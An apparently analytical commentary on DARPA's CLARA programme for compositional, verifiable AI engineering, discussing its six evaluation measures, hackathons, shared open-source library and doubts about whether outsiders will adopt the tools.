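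*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), written by the programme's manager, sets out six measures. Five apply to the research teams. For instance, their systems must be fully verifiable without making more errors than the best existing ones, and by the second phase must combine at least three kinds of AI. The sixth applies to a separate group that builds a common library from the teams' software. Independent evaluators will check whether the parts work together. No organisation can both develop the methods and build the library, so the library's builders have to understand code that others wrote.

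CLARA also includes two hackathons, where each research team has to solve a new problem using tools from the library. The winner can earn an extra payment of about $30,000. The hackathons, which had no equivalent in XAI, are a sensible way to find out early whether anyone besides a tool's developers can use it.

One prospective bidder asked whether teams would tune their methods to the evaluators' chosen problems. DARPA answered that the hackathons are only part of one of the six measures, and that most of the others use problems the teams propose. This reduces the risk the bidder raised but increases the risk that teams will propose problems that suit their methods. The evaluators have to catch this when they help decide which existing system each team must match.

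The open-source rule and the separate library address the complaint that funders discover the value of tools only after missing their goal. If CLARA's theory fails but its library works, everyone will be able to see which promise DARPA kept. Upkeep is less certain, because Grosof lists work to mature the tools and build a commercial community only as a "potential" next step. None of the six measures counts users outside the programme, so CLARA could pass them all in 2028 even if no outsider had installed the library.
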